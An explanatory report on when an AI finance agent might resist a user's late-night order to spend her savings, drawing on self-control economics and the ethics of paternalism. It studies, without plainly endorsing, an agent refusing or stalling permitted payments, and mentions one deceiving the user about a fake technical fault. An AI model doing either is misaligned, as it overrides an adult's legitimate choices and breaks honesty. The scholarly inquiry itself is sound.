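# AI Systems That Resist Their Principal's Short-Term Preferences for Long-Term Benefit

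## What it means for an AI system to resist its principal's short-term wishes

An AI system resists its principal's short-term preferences when it holds back from carrying out an instruction because doing so would deprive the principal of something they want more in the long run. It may ask a question, delay or refuse. Economists have studied the underlying problem, self-control, since the 1950s, and philosophers have long argued over when one person may interfere with another for the other's good. Both lines of work now bear on AI assistants, especially AI agents, which send messages, sign forms and make payments as well as answer questions. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems meant to support human flourishing, lists as underexplored the questions of when a system may constrain, redirect or resist what a user says they want and who has the standing to decide.

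This report uses one invented example throughout. Mara pays for a finance agent, an AI system with access to her accounts, and has told it to protect her savings. At 11.40 one night she orders it to spend £900 of those savings on something she wants now, a payment it could make in seconds.

Mara's agent can be completely loyal to her and still have to choose, because both instructions are hers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a different problem, in which a platform deploys a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. That agent is disloyal, and loyalty to the buyer would solve the problem. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) borrows a distinction from political representation for cases like Mara's, between a delegate, who does what people say, and a trustee, who does what is in their interest even against their short-term preferences.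 The labels fit Mara's case imperfectly, because even a delegate who wanted only to do as she said would have to account for both of her instructions.

### One person, two instructions

A principal is a person or organisation that an AI system acts for and whose instructions it gives weight to. A system can have several principals at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users as Claude's principals. In the finance agent's case, the relevant principal is Mara.

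The user's short-term preference is what she wants when the reward is at hand. Her long-term preference is what she wants for that same moment when she judges it from a distance in time, so it can be about what happens at 11.40 tonight as well as about her old age. A myopic instruction serves a short-term preference at the expense of a long-term one. Researchers have begun to test language models on such conflicts. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) describes a benchmark of 250 scenarios, in domains such as health and finance, that set a user's long-term goal against an immediate preference that interferes with it. Each scenario includes a statement of which one is the user's genuine objective, which an agent in real use would not have.

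Economists have described how one person can give conflicting orders, as if they were two people. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, Schelling (1978) collected the tricks people play on themselves, such as putting the alarm clock across the room or not buying their own cigarettes. He observed that these people behave like two people competing for control. The "straight" one is in command most of the time, but the wayward one needs only occasional control to spoil the plan. He used "egonomics" to mean managing oneself with the methods one would use on somebody else. Shefrin and Thaler (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1981, modelled a person as an organisation with a planner, who cares about satisfaction over a whole lifetime, and a doer, who cares only about satisfaction now. The planner can use willpower, which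 works but takes mental effort, or rules such as "protect my savings" that limit what the doer may decide (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017).

Thaler and Shefrin treated the planner as a principal and the doer as the planner's wayward agent. Mara's software has all of Mara as its principal, so in their model it can take instructions from her planner in the spring and from her doer at 11.40.

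The two theories differ on whether one self has authority over the others. The planner has built-in seniority because only the planner looks at the whole of a life. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, denied that any self has this seniority in the cases that interested him. He saw selves that take turns in command, each with strong views about what the others should do. He claimed only that people act as if this were so.

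A person's earlier and later wishes often differ without conflicting, and an agent that treated every difference as suspect would be unbearable. Schelling illustrated the distinction with a hotel room. Someone who expects to want a film tonight normally makes sure the room has a television, because the later wish is the one that counts. Someone else expects to want the film and for that reason asks for a room without a television. If Mara saves money in March for a holiday and spends it on the holiday in July, she resembles the first guest. She resembles the second only if, in March, she wanted her 11.40 wishes not to prevail.

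Even then she may have changed her mind. A departure from an earlier plan is a lapse if the person would reverse it on reflection, and a change of mind if she would stand by it. Mara may have had a pay rise, or may have decided that she has been too frugal for years. She would type the same order whether she had lapsed or changed her mind. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, gave two examples of similar behaviour. One person, told by his doctor to eat less for the sake of his heart, goes on a midnight binge. Others have resolved out of vanity to starve themselves thin, and one day abandon the resolution and have a good meal in good company. Most people would want to stop the binge, but many would be glad to see the good meal.

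Both definitions rest on what the person would say on reflection, and at 11.40 nobody has that answer, Mara included.

### When resistance is paternalism

The obvious complaint against an agent that will not simply pay is that it treats Mara like a child. Philosophers call this paternalism, and the word has a fairly exact meaning. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that one party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, under three conditions:

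- the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
- the other has not consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote the other's interests, values or good.

Dworkin calls the interference condition the trickiest, as the case of the finance agent illustrates. If the agent declines to pay and Mara can pay through her banking app herself, it has withheld help, but it is doubtful that it has taken away any liberty. It clearly has if it is her only way to get to the money or if it locks the account. A lie is another clear case on Dworkin's list. An agent that falsely reported a technical fault to stall her until morning would interfere with her autonomy even if she could pay another way.

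Views on whether paternalism is ever right usually divide into soft and hard. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is uninformed or involuntary, or when someone needs to find out whether it is. Dworkin explains the difference with John Stuart Mill's example of a man who is about to walk across a damaged bridge and can't be made to understand the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is permissible, at least sometimes, to stop him even then. On the soft view, Mara's agent could hold the payment while it checked that she knew, say, that her rent was due on Friday, and would pay if she did.

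The "voluntary" condition is harder to apply than the "informed" one, because cravings vary in strength. In *A Restriction Maybe, but Is It Paternalism?*, a 2007 essay on government regulation, Trout suggests that the ordinary biases of competent adults may make many of their decisions less than fully voluntary. If so, a strong late-night urge might be enough for a soft paternalist to justify interfering with Mara's choice. That is a large step, because nearly everybody has these biases nearly all the time, and a soft paternalism that treated each of them as a defect of the will would permit most of what hard paternalism permits.

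London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, set a stricter test for AI systems. They adapt an older philosophical example about two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that he steps onto the downtown one, and his friend drags him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because four conditions hold. The friend knows what the traveller would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly. The traveller does not know a fact that would change his choice. There is no way to tell him in time. And the burden of being dragged off does not outweigh the risk it averts, as it would if the friend had injured him. They expect such cases to be rare. They should be even rarer for an agent like Mara's, because it is in conversation with her and can nearly always tell her the missing fact, after which the test no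 longer justifies interfering. Mara may also not be missing any fact, since people who break a resolution often know what they are doing.

### Resistance that Mara asked for

Mara told the agent to protect her savings, which distinguishes it from a busybody and bears directly on Dworkin's condition about consent. Dworkin writes that any sensible view has to distinguish good done to people at their request from good thrust upon them. Trout goes further, arguing that a restriction placed on competent adults is not paternalism at all if they accept it.

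The argument behind this depends on the meaning of "against one's will", a phrase that appears in many definitions of paternalism. On a narrow reading, an act is against a person's will if it frustrates whatever desire is driving the person at the moment. On a broad reading, it has to go against every desire the person would claim if asked. Trout's example is somebody who wants a pastry every morning and also wants to retire with more money. Moving the pastry money into a pension would frustrate the first desire and serve the second, so it would be against this person's will only on the narrow reading. The same is true of an agent that makes Mara wait.

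This seems right, but how far it applies depends on exactly what she agreed to. "Protect my savings" states a goal but doesn't settle whether the agent may refuse her to achieve it. If she had said "if I try to spend more than £200 after ten at night, make me wait until morning", a delay would plainly be what she had asked for, but a month-long refusal would not.

Another possibility is that the order at 11.40 withdraws the consent. Schelling asked whether we must keep a promise to frustrate someone later, and whether we may, if that person then releases us from it. Under American law, as he described it, the answer is mostly no. A person cannot check into a weight-loss camp and legally bind the management to keep him there when he asks to leave. Arrangements meant to survive a later objection, known as Ulysses contracts, need a separate justification.

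*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition of paternalism than Dworkin's, under which the interference only has to go against the person's preferences or desires. By that standard, an agent that refuses Mara at 11.40 acts paternalistically regardless of what she told it in the spring. The disagreement is partly verbal, since someone who accepts the wider definition can still think that a prior request makes the interference much easier to justify.

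The request gives the agent a standard that is Mara's own. Without it, an agent that inferred from her spending history that she would be happier with more money in the bank would be substituting its own assessment for her words. Trout allows governments to do something like this when a fully informed decision-maker, judging by an unbiased standard, would not have made the choice in question. He adds that long-term goals should not always take priority, since people are bad at predicting what will make them happy. Letting software make that judgement is much more contentious than having it remember what Mara asked for.

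### When the helper can spend the money

The helpers in Schelling's essays were friends, hostesses and banks. In 1980 he described Christmas savings accounts, in which customers deposited money every week and withdrew nothing until November. Some accepted a lower interest rate because the bank kept them from spending the money early. He also proposed measuring temptations by their "time to indulgence", the interval between the first urge and the act, during which somebody can warn the person or talk them out of it. For a cigarette the interval is seconds or minutes, and for a drink it might be hours.

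Someone who decided at night to spend £900 used to have to wait, because the shop and the bank were shut and any friend holding the money was asleep. Most of these delays were not designed as protection, but some were deliberate. Schelling noted that the law's chief defence against impetuous decisions is compulsory delay, as when an office issues marriage licences only in the daytime. An agent with payment authority removes nearly all of this delay. It works at any hour, needs only one sentence from its principal, and acts on the latest instruction unless someone has designed it otherwise.

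Schrage criticizes that last habit in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, an MIT working paper that applies egonomics to AI agents. Economists who study delegation usually worry about an agent that pursues its own interests, but Schrage worries about a perfectly faithful one, which by default serves whichever self is at the prompt. In his example, a chief financial officer has told an agent to flag any vendor renewal above 5% before accepting it, and at 11pm orders it to push one through anyway. Under Schrage's design, the agent records that the order breaks the earlier rule and shows the officer the conflict, instead of complying or refusing. It does this under standing instructions that Schrage calls a charter. The paper argues for this design but reports no experiment, and Schrage says that it uses game theory's vocabulary without the mathematics. Still, his claim that there is no neutral default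 holds up without data. The agent follows one of Mara's instructions if it pays and the other if it waits, so letting the latest instruction win is also a choice that somebody made.

Wrongly obeying and wrongly refusing also do more harm when an AI system acts for its user than when it only gives advice. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that conversational AI should owe its users a fiduciary duty, the obligation a lawyer or trustee has to put a client's interests first. One objection is that such an assistant would refuse to give tips on the best vape because vaping is unhealthy. The paper takes this objection seriously but replies that the duty need not make an assistant overbearing. Whether or not that assistant gives the tips, though, the user still does the buying. Mara's agent makes the purchase itself. If it wrongly obeys, her money is gone, and if it wrongly refuses, it has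 stopped an adult from using her own money.

In 1982, Schelling wondered whether he could arrange for his bank to reject a cheque if a test showed that his "impostor" self had signed it, and concluded that he could not, or not easily. An AI agent could run a test like this on every order with almost no effort, but it is far less clear whether any test can tell a person's impostor self from the real one.

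### Harm to the principal only

This section concerns instructions that harm the person who gives them. If Mara ordered her agent to defraud a neighbour, the reason to refuse would be the harm to the neighbour, and nothing Mara had agreed to in advance would matter. Mixing reasons that protect the principal with reasons that protect other people makes it hard to judge how strong either kind is. Schelling noticed that he had mixed them himself. He would help to keep a violent drinker sober even if he believed that the man's true self came out only when he drank, because he was also thinking of the man's wife and children.

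The line is harder to draw in practice than in theory. Trout points out that conduct affecting nobody else is hard to find, since even a motorcyclist who dies because they weren't wearing a helmet affects their family and perhaps the driver of the car involved. Mara's savings could easily be meant for somebody else's school fees. So we must stipulate that the £900 is hers alone, the purchase is legal, and nobody else is counting on the money.

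## How present bias leads people to give instructions they later regret

Mara's two instructions could conflict even if nothing had changed between them, including her pay, what she knew and what she liked. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) explained how by imagining someone who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed stock of money over time and later gets the chance to reconsider it. He showed that this person will generally abandon the plan even if everything turns out as expected.

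The cause is the way people discount the future, giving a pleasure less weight the further off it is. Strotz distinguished this from caring about a particular date. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. But the weight he gives the champagne because of its distance changes as the day approaches.

People who discount the future at a constant rate don't change their plans merely because time passes. Suppose that in 1956 someone values a pleasure in 1958 at 10% less than the same pleasure in 1957. At a constant rate, they will still value it at 10% less when 1957 arrives, so they will keep to whatever they had decided about the two years. Strotz called this the harmony case and proved that only a constant rate guarantees it. He supposed that most people start life with a different pattern, which overvalues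 whatever is close. He pointed to resolutions, which people often plan to begin next month, and to the US Army's custom of attracting volunteers who wanted to be in the army, but not yet, by offering them a furlough that started on the day they enlisted.

### The same purchase, a week apart

Economists usually describe this pattern with a formula from Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*. It came from a model of altruism between generations, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used it for the conflict between one person's present and future selves:

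value now = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is a person's satisfaction in the current period, u₁ their satisfaction in the next period, and so on, with dissatisfaction as negative numbers. The symbol δ (delta) stands for ordinary patience. It reduces the weight of satisfaction by the same proportion for each further period of waiting, with no reduction at δ = 1. The symbol β (beta) multiplies all later satisfaction. At β = 1 it has no effect, and the formula gives Strotz's harmony case. Below 1 it gives present bias, increasing the weight of current satisfaction relative to later satisfaction by a factor of 1/β.

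Let Mara's β be 0.7, which Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, took as a typical value, and let her δ be 1. The purchase gives her 100 units of satisfaction tonight and costs her 130 later, when she has to go without whatever the £900 would have paid for. (These are units of satisfaction, not pounds. The money leaves her account at once, but she feels the loss later.)

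- At 11.40 on the night: 100 − (0.7 × 130) = 100 − 91 = +9, so she buys.
- A week earlier: 0.7 × (100 − 130) = −21, so she plans not to.

The purchase is the same as it was a week earlier. Both the pleasure and the cost lay in the future then, so β reduced both. On the night, the pleasure is immediate, so β reduces only the cost.

If Mara foresees this a week ahead, she would give up as much as 21 units of satisfaction on that day to guarantee that the payment won't go through. At 11.40 she would give up as much as 9 units to get round the guarantee. The larger figure doesn't by itself show that the guarantee should hold, because the two figures come from different moments, and whether her earlier view deserves priority is a separate question.

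Present bias is easy to confuse with impatience. If Mara had no present bias (β = 1) but a δ of 0.7, and the cost arrived one week after the purchase, she would again value the purchase at +9 on the night. A week earlier she would have valued it at (0.7 × 100) − (0.49 × 130) = +6.3, so she would already have planned to buy it. She would care very little about next month, but her preferences would not conflict over time, and an agent that stopped her would be following neither her earlier instruction nor her later one.

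Present bias also doesn't make every tempting purchase a mistake. With β = 0.7 and a later cost of 130, Mara's judgements in advance and at night differ only if the purchase is worth between 91 and 130 to her. She wouldn't order it even at night if it were worth less, and she would have approved it in advance if it were worth more.

### Whether she sees it coming

Mara will ask for protection only if she expects to need it. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares two kinds of people who have the same present bias but different expectations of themselves. Naive people believe that their future selves will want what they want now. Sophisticated people know exactly how biased their future selves will be. A naive Mara decides a week ahead that the purchase isn't worth it, assumes she will still think so on the night, and sees no reason to have anyone stop her. A sophisticated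 Mara knows that she will order it, and would give up the 21.

Only sophisticated people, then, want fewer options. O'Donoghue and Rabin take alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of some sophistication. They also think that people underestimate their self-control problems, since smokers repeatedly fail to quit while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

A little overconfidence is enough to stop someone from asking for help. Laibson's 2015 paper considers a person whose β is 0.7 but who expects it to be 0.85. If Mara were like this, she would know that she has a weakness, but she would predict that on the night she will value the purchase at 100 − (0.85 × 130) = −10.5 and turn it down. She would therefore give up nothing to be stopped. Any forecast of β above about 0.77 (100 divided by 130) has the same effect. This is a problem for an agent that guards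 only the people who have asked, because many of those who are going to lapse will not have asked, and their silence looks the same as that of people who have no problem.

Self-knowledge can also make things worse. In one of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone has a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it. The films improve each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias waits for the last one. Now let β be ½:

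- A naive person skips the first two films, because half of 13 is 6.5, which beats both 3 and 5. On the third Saturday, 8 now beats 6.5 and they give in.
- A sophisticated person reasons backwards. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would compare 5 now with half of 8 and take the 5. Knowing that too, on the first Saturday they compare 3 now with half of 5, and see the worst film of the month.

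On the first Saturday, the sophisticated person would happily commit to seeing the last film, because even at half weight it is worth 6.5 to them, while that day's film is worth 3. Without a way to commit, they can only foresee that waiting is pointless.

The result is reversed for unpleasant tasks. If people must instead miss one of the four films to write a report, a naive person puts it off three times and misses the best film. A sophisticated person foresees this and writes the report on the second Saturday. Foresight therefore helps with chores but may hurt with treats such as Mara's purchase. On this model, an agent that only convinced her that she always gives in might lead her to buy sooner. The information is safer if she can also act on it, such as by setting a rule that will hold.

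### How strong the bias is

The simplest way to look for present bias is to ask people the same question in advance and again on the spot. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, did this with 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam. They concealed that it was an experiment and said they were giving away free snacks. Each person chose an apple, a banana, crisps, nuts or one of two kinds of chocolate bar to receive a week later. When the researchers came back that week, they let everyone choose again, and people picked far more of the unhealthy snacks than they had in advance.

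This shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because nobody knows how much more a given person enjoys a Mars bar than an apple. To estimate β, researchers need choices that people can adjust by degrees. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) collected such choices from 102 participants at Berkeley, who did tedious work over several weeks, transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows of Tetris. In the first week, participants used a slider to divide tasks between the second and third weeks. The exchange rate varied, so that doing one task sooner might save them half a task later, or one and a half. In the second week, with the first batch of work due that day, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers put only one of these decisions into effect, which gave participants a reason to take each one seriously.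 Everyone who finished received the same $100 in the seventh week, so the choices affected when participants worked but not how much they were paid.

Augenblick and colleagues found that people assigned themselves about 9% more work when choosing a week ahead than when choosing on the day itself. The same participants showed almost no present bias when dividing cash between earlier and later dates.

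The gap between work and money makes sense because the formula describes satisfaction, which need not come at the same time as a payment. Someone who receives $20 today can spend it later, and someone who will receive it next month may be able to borrow in the meantime. Many older experiments found present bias for money, but some may have been measuring mistrust. People who worry that an experimenter won't pay them in a month will favour cash now, which looks just like present bias. Augenblick and colleagues cite several studies in which the effect nearly vanished once researchers made later payments as reliable and convenient as immediate ones.

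Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this divide-a-budget method. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. They estimated the overall average at 0.95, with values close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for effort. They also found signs that researchers had somewhat over-reported results showing present bias. Two of their corrections for this put the effort estimate at 0.90 and 0.93, but another put it at 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias.

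These numbers are a problem for the worked example because, with a β of 0.9, Mara would value the purchase at 100 − 117 = −17 on the night and would not order it. Her two judgements would conflict only over purchases worth between 117 and 130, a much narrower range than before. To support his figure of 0.7, Laibson cited models of how households save and spend over their lives, not experiments of this kind.

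This does not show that late-night lapses are rare. Transcribing Greek letters is dull, and people's reluctance to do it may be a poor guide to how strongly they are tempted by something they badly want. Estimates for a whole group are also of little use in judging its most biased members, who presumably most need a guard on their savings. Still, 0.7 is an assumption about Mara, and an agent that assumed it of every customer would treat many sound purchases as suspect.

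### Other reasons for the same order

Present bias is only one possible cause of a reversal like Mara's, and some of the others call for different help.

One cause of instructions people later regret is a passing bodily or emotional state. George Loewenstein argued that visceral states such as hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue change what people want within hours or minutes, and that people in one state are bad at imagining another. In an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, participants chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried it and become curious about the answers.

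Read and van Leeuwen designed their study to detect this too. They approached some people right after lunch and others late in the afternoon. The hungry ones chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than the ones who had just eaten. Present bias can't explain that, because neither group would get a snack immediately. Since people also switched towards unhealthy snacks a week later, both effects seem to be real.

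Suppose Mara's £900 buys something that will arrive in ten days. Under the formula, both the pleasure and the cost are then in the future even at 11.40, so she values the purchase at −21 and doesn't order it, unless ordering is a pleasure in itself. If she orders it anyway, a visceral state explains this more easily, because she is excited and overestimates how much she will want the thing in ten days. But she can make the same kind of mistake when she is calmer. When she set her rule in the spring, she may have underestimated how much some later purchase would mean to her, in which case the rule rests on a bad forecast.

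*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models temptation without preference reversals. A person has stable preferences over sets of options, and a tempting option makes her worse off even if she resists it. Suppose the purchase would leave Mara 30 units worse off and its pull on her is 20 units. She resists because the pull is smaller than the harm, but resisting leaves her 20 units worse off, so she would give up as much as 20 units to have the option removed. If the pull is 40, she gives in and ends up 30 units worse off than if she had never had the choice. In this model, a guard has value even on evenings when Mara gives no order, because it spares her the struggle. She would still face that struggle if she could always talk the agent into paying.

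Some reversals may come from optimism instead. In an experiment on people's working time, the economist Matthew Gibson compared models of inconsistency by how people responded to information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause and were consistent with optimism. They also suggested that such information can reduce procrastination. If Mara orders the purchase because she expects, as she does every month, to make up the money easily the next month, seeing her last six statements might help her more than a lock would.

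Uncertainty is the explanation that most changes what an agent should do. Suppose Mara has no present bias (β = 1, δ = 1) but doesn't know in the spring whether her boiler will survive the year. If it breaks, spending the £900 will cost her 200 units, and if it doesn't, only 60. The chances are even, so the average cost is 130, the same as before. The purchase is still worth 100, so if she has to decide in the spring, she decides against it to avoid an average loss of 30. By 11.40 on the night, she knows the boiler is fine, so the purchase gains her 40 and she orders it.

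An agent that had only Mara's two instructions could not tell whether she was biased or uncertain. If she were biased, she would give up as much as 21 to have her choice removed. If she were uncertain, she would give up as much as 20 to keep it, because being free to decide later gives her an even chance of gaining 40. Holding the uncertain Mara to the plan would take away that chance without protecting her from anything.

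In 1955, Strotz asked why people don't bind themselves more often. His answer was that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. Similarly, Laibson calculated in 2015 that the harder it is to predict how burdensome a task will be on a given day, the less a present-biased person gains by committing to a deadline.

Present bias gives people a reason to want precommitment, while uncertainty gives them a reason to want flexibility, so one way to separate the two causes is to offer both options and see which people will pay for. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) applied this test to people who say they value their privacy but give personal data away for very little, which many researchers had blamed on present bias. In an online field experiment that put prices on precommitment and flexibility, people preferred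 flexibility, as we would expect if their difficulty is not knowing what will happen to their data. Savings may well be different, since Mara has a much better idea of what losing £900 would mean than most people have of what a company will do with their browsing history. But her agent could run the same test by asking her, when she is calm, whether she would rather have a rule she can't easily break or one she can revise.

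## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count

Asking Mara while she is calm favours her calm preferences. If she says in the spring that her spring preferences should outrank her late-night ones, she is judging with the same detachment as when she made the savings rule, so her answer adds little independent support. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008), a paper on how to judge people's welfare when their choices conflict, raises this problem for any choice about which of a person's choices should count. Someone has to make that choice at a particular moment, and anyone who distrusts that moment can ask for another choice about it, without end.

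So an agent that holds back for Mara's benefit needs another standard of benefit, and economists and philosophers have proposed several. The purchase from the last section is worth 100 to her on the night and costs her 130 later. It is a convenient test for these standards because she opposes it a week ahead but wants it at 11.40 on the night.

### Judging without present bias

The simplest proposal, the long-run criterion, keeps everything about a person's preferences except present bias. It sets β to 1, so the purchase has a net value of 100 − 130 = −30, and the agent should not make it. Economists who use the β-δ model to assess policies often judge welfare this way.

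One argument for favoring Mara's earlier view is that she holds it more often. On every day before the purchase, she compares the pleasure and the cost as 100 to 130. She compares them differently only on the night itself, at 11.40. Bernheim and Rangel reply that the result depends on what we count. If we count how often people face each kind of decision, the on-the-spot view might win, since people make many of their purchases on the spot. A view that someone rarely holds may also still be the best one.

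The disagreement is about when Mara sees the purchase more clearly. A defender of the distant view can say that a week ahead she is free of whatever causes lapses of self-control. A defender of the near view can say that people intellectualise a reward from a distance and only properly appreciate it when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel set out both positions and conclude that no record of her choices could decide between them. I think they are right, so the long-run criterion assumes, without showing, that present bias is an error.

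### Looking for agreement

Another approach, which economists call the multi-self Pareto criterion, treats Mara at each moment as a separate person and counts a change as an improvement only if it is better for all of these selves. Mara last week and Mara at 11.40 disagree about whether to buy or save, so neither choice counts as an improvement on the other.

The criterion also has an odd consequence if each self cares only about the present and the future, as economists usually assume. Someone who saves everything for the last day of their life cannot do better by this standard, even without present bias, because any earlier spending would leave the last self worse off. Bernheim and Rangel object that the assumption can't be tested by observing choices, since nobody can choose what they consumed in the past.

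Their own standard is based on a person's choices instead of on separate selves. One option is better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when the better one is available. This standard never overrules a choice, and they prove that no other standard with that property can rank more options. Mara's earlier and later judgements differ on purchases worth between 91 and 130 to her. Her agent needs a ranking only in that range, and the standard doesn't provide one there.

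The standard can fail to rank options in other cases too. The sophisticated film-goer foresaw giving in later and so used the coupon on the worst film. Because the best film was also available, the standard will not rank it above the worst. Bernheim and Rangel consider fixing this by counting only decisions that settle everything at once, not those made in stages. The film-goer would then count as preferring the best film, because they would happily have committed to it on the first Saturday. But the fix doesn't resolve Mara's case, because she can decide in one step either a week ahead or on the night, and she chooses differently at those two times.

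### Discarding only mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel allow choices to be excluded only if the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out does not show that these visitors wanted to be hit. People can make such mistakes because they fail to pay attention, forget a relevant fact or misjudge the consequences. Evidence other than choices can reveal these mistakes, and sometimes a test of what the person knew is enough.

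If Mara has forgotten that her rent is due on Friday, her spring instruction should count instead of her order. The same is true if a countdown on a website has falsely convinced her that the price will double at midnight. But the same test applies to the spring instruction, which shouldn't count if she gave it after misreading her pension statement.

The scope of this standard depends on what counts as an error of information. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that repeated drug use makes part of the brain's forecasting system malfunction around cues associated with the drug. They would therefore ignore choices made near those cues and rely on choices made elsewhere. Their argument rests on evidence of a specific mechanism, so it does not extend to every late-night craving. Mara's strong wish for a new coat is not evidence that she has misunderstood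 anything. If she has her facts right, both of her instructions count, and the standard does not determine which one to follow.

### What she would want if informed and calm

A bolder approach is to work out what Mara would choose under better conditions. Trout takes this approach to government intervention, judging it by what a fully informed decision-maker would have done. He means an ordinary person, as they could become with reasonable time and effort, rather than a perfect reasoner. This person would also know about their own biases, such as people's routine tendency to overestimate how long a new possession will keep them happy. Mara might well cancel the order if she took that in.

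In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that there need not be an answer to what a person would choose without errors of reasoning. They call the attempt to reconstruct such preferences "preference purification". In their view, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and nobody has explained the psychology of that inner agent.

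Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe is in a cafeteria, and he takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is an imaginary person who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He must choose the same one regardless of placement only if his reasoning shows that it is worth more to him. It may not, because there may be no correct formula for trading health against enjoyment. He would then break no rule of reasoning by taking whichever was more prominent. If he insisted on a fixed preference, he would have to make one up, so it could hardly be a preference that Joe had all along.

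Self-control doesn't help here either, although people often list a lack of it among the errors to correct. It would let Mara act on her judgement that saving matters more, but it can't supply that judgement. Infante and colleagues also point out that an inconsistency is little evidence of which choice was wrong. In one experiment, students who had been given a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. We can call this difference irrational without knowing whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

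Infante and colleagues concede two points that matter for an agent. When energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, it is reasonable to assume customers want the lowest bill and to call any other choice a mistake. They also accept that a model of a person with a far-sighted part and a short-sighted part may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. If Mara has set the same savings rule five times, and broken it and complained each time, she is closer to these drug users than to Joe.

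Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification does not need an inner agent. It can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This seems to me a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it does not settle which preference the AI should follow. Mara could make her preferences coherent by giving up either "protect my savings" or "spend £900 of them".

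### Desires about desires, and plans for a life

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called people's desires about their own desires second-order desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. Trout applies the idea to saving, arguing that people who want to retire with more money also want the judgement and willpower to do so.

Giving weight to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, has an advantage over every standard that compares Mara at different times. She may order the purchase at 11.40 and wish at the same moment that she didn't want it. An agent that gave weight to this wish would not have to rank her spring self above her present one. But second-order desires don't always favour restraint. Mara may equally wish that she could spend money on herself without feeling guilty. Like any other desire, a second-order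 desire can come from a parent or last for ten minutes, so there must be some further reason to treat it as authoritative.

London and Heidari use a person's life plan to decide which preferences should count. They build on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. They distinguish a person's considered values, the informed goals that make up their idea of a good life, from other preferences the person happens to act on. Choosing by a preference that departs from those values is harmless in trivial matters, such as picking a pencil to sign a form, but they consider it a breakdown in agency when the choice is momentous.

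Their mathematics is more permissive about the purchase than that sounds. They score a way of living separately on each of the person's goals and do not add up the scores. One way of living is better than another only if it scores higher on at least one goal and lower on none. If Mara's considered goals include both security and enjoyment, buying scores higher on enjoyment and saving scores higher on security, so neither is better overall and she has reason to choose either. The standard counts against the purchase only if the item serves none of her goals or if she has set the money aside for one that matters to her, so an agent would have to know what the savings are for.

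### The case against favouring the long term

The argument so far has put the burden of proof on Mara's late-night self. Critics of paternalism question this, since the pleasure she would get is as real as the later harm. Infante and colleagues use the analogy of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right, but the child isn't making a mistake in wanting the chocolate, because eating it really is pleasant.

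There is also evidence that people come to regret restraint. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz asked 63 people at an airport and in a city park to recall having to choose between work and pleasure, either in the past week or at least five years before, and to rate their present regret from 1 (none) to 7. Average regret among those who had chosen work was 2.0 for recent choices and 3.4 for old ones, while among those who had chosen pleasure it was 2.2 for recent choices and 1.4 for old ones. In another study, students thinking about last week's winter break mostly regretted not having worked, studied or saved more, while students thinking about the previous year's break mostly regretted not having enjoyed themselves more. Alumni looking back forty years regretted missed enjoyment even more strongly.

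Keinan and Kivetz explain the pattern by arguing that guilt about indulgence fades over time, while the sense of having missed out persists or grows. If they are right, Mara's calm judgement may also be biased, because guilt weighs more heavily when people decide than when they look back. The pattern also fills part of the gap that Bernheim and Rangel left. People can't choose their past consumption, but they can say how they feel about it, and these people did not feel as they would if they cared only about the future.

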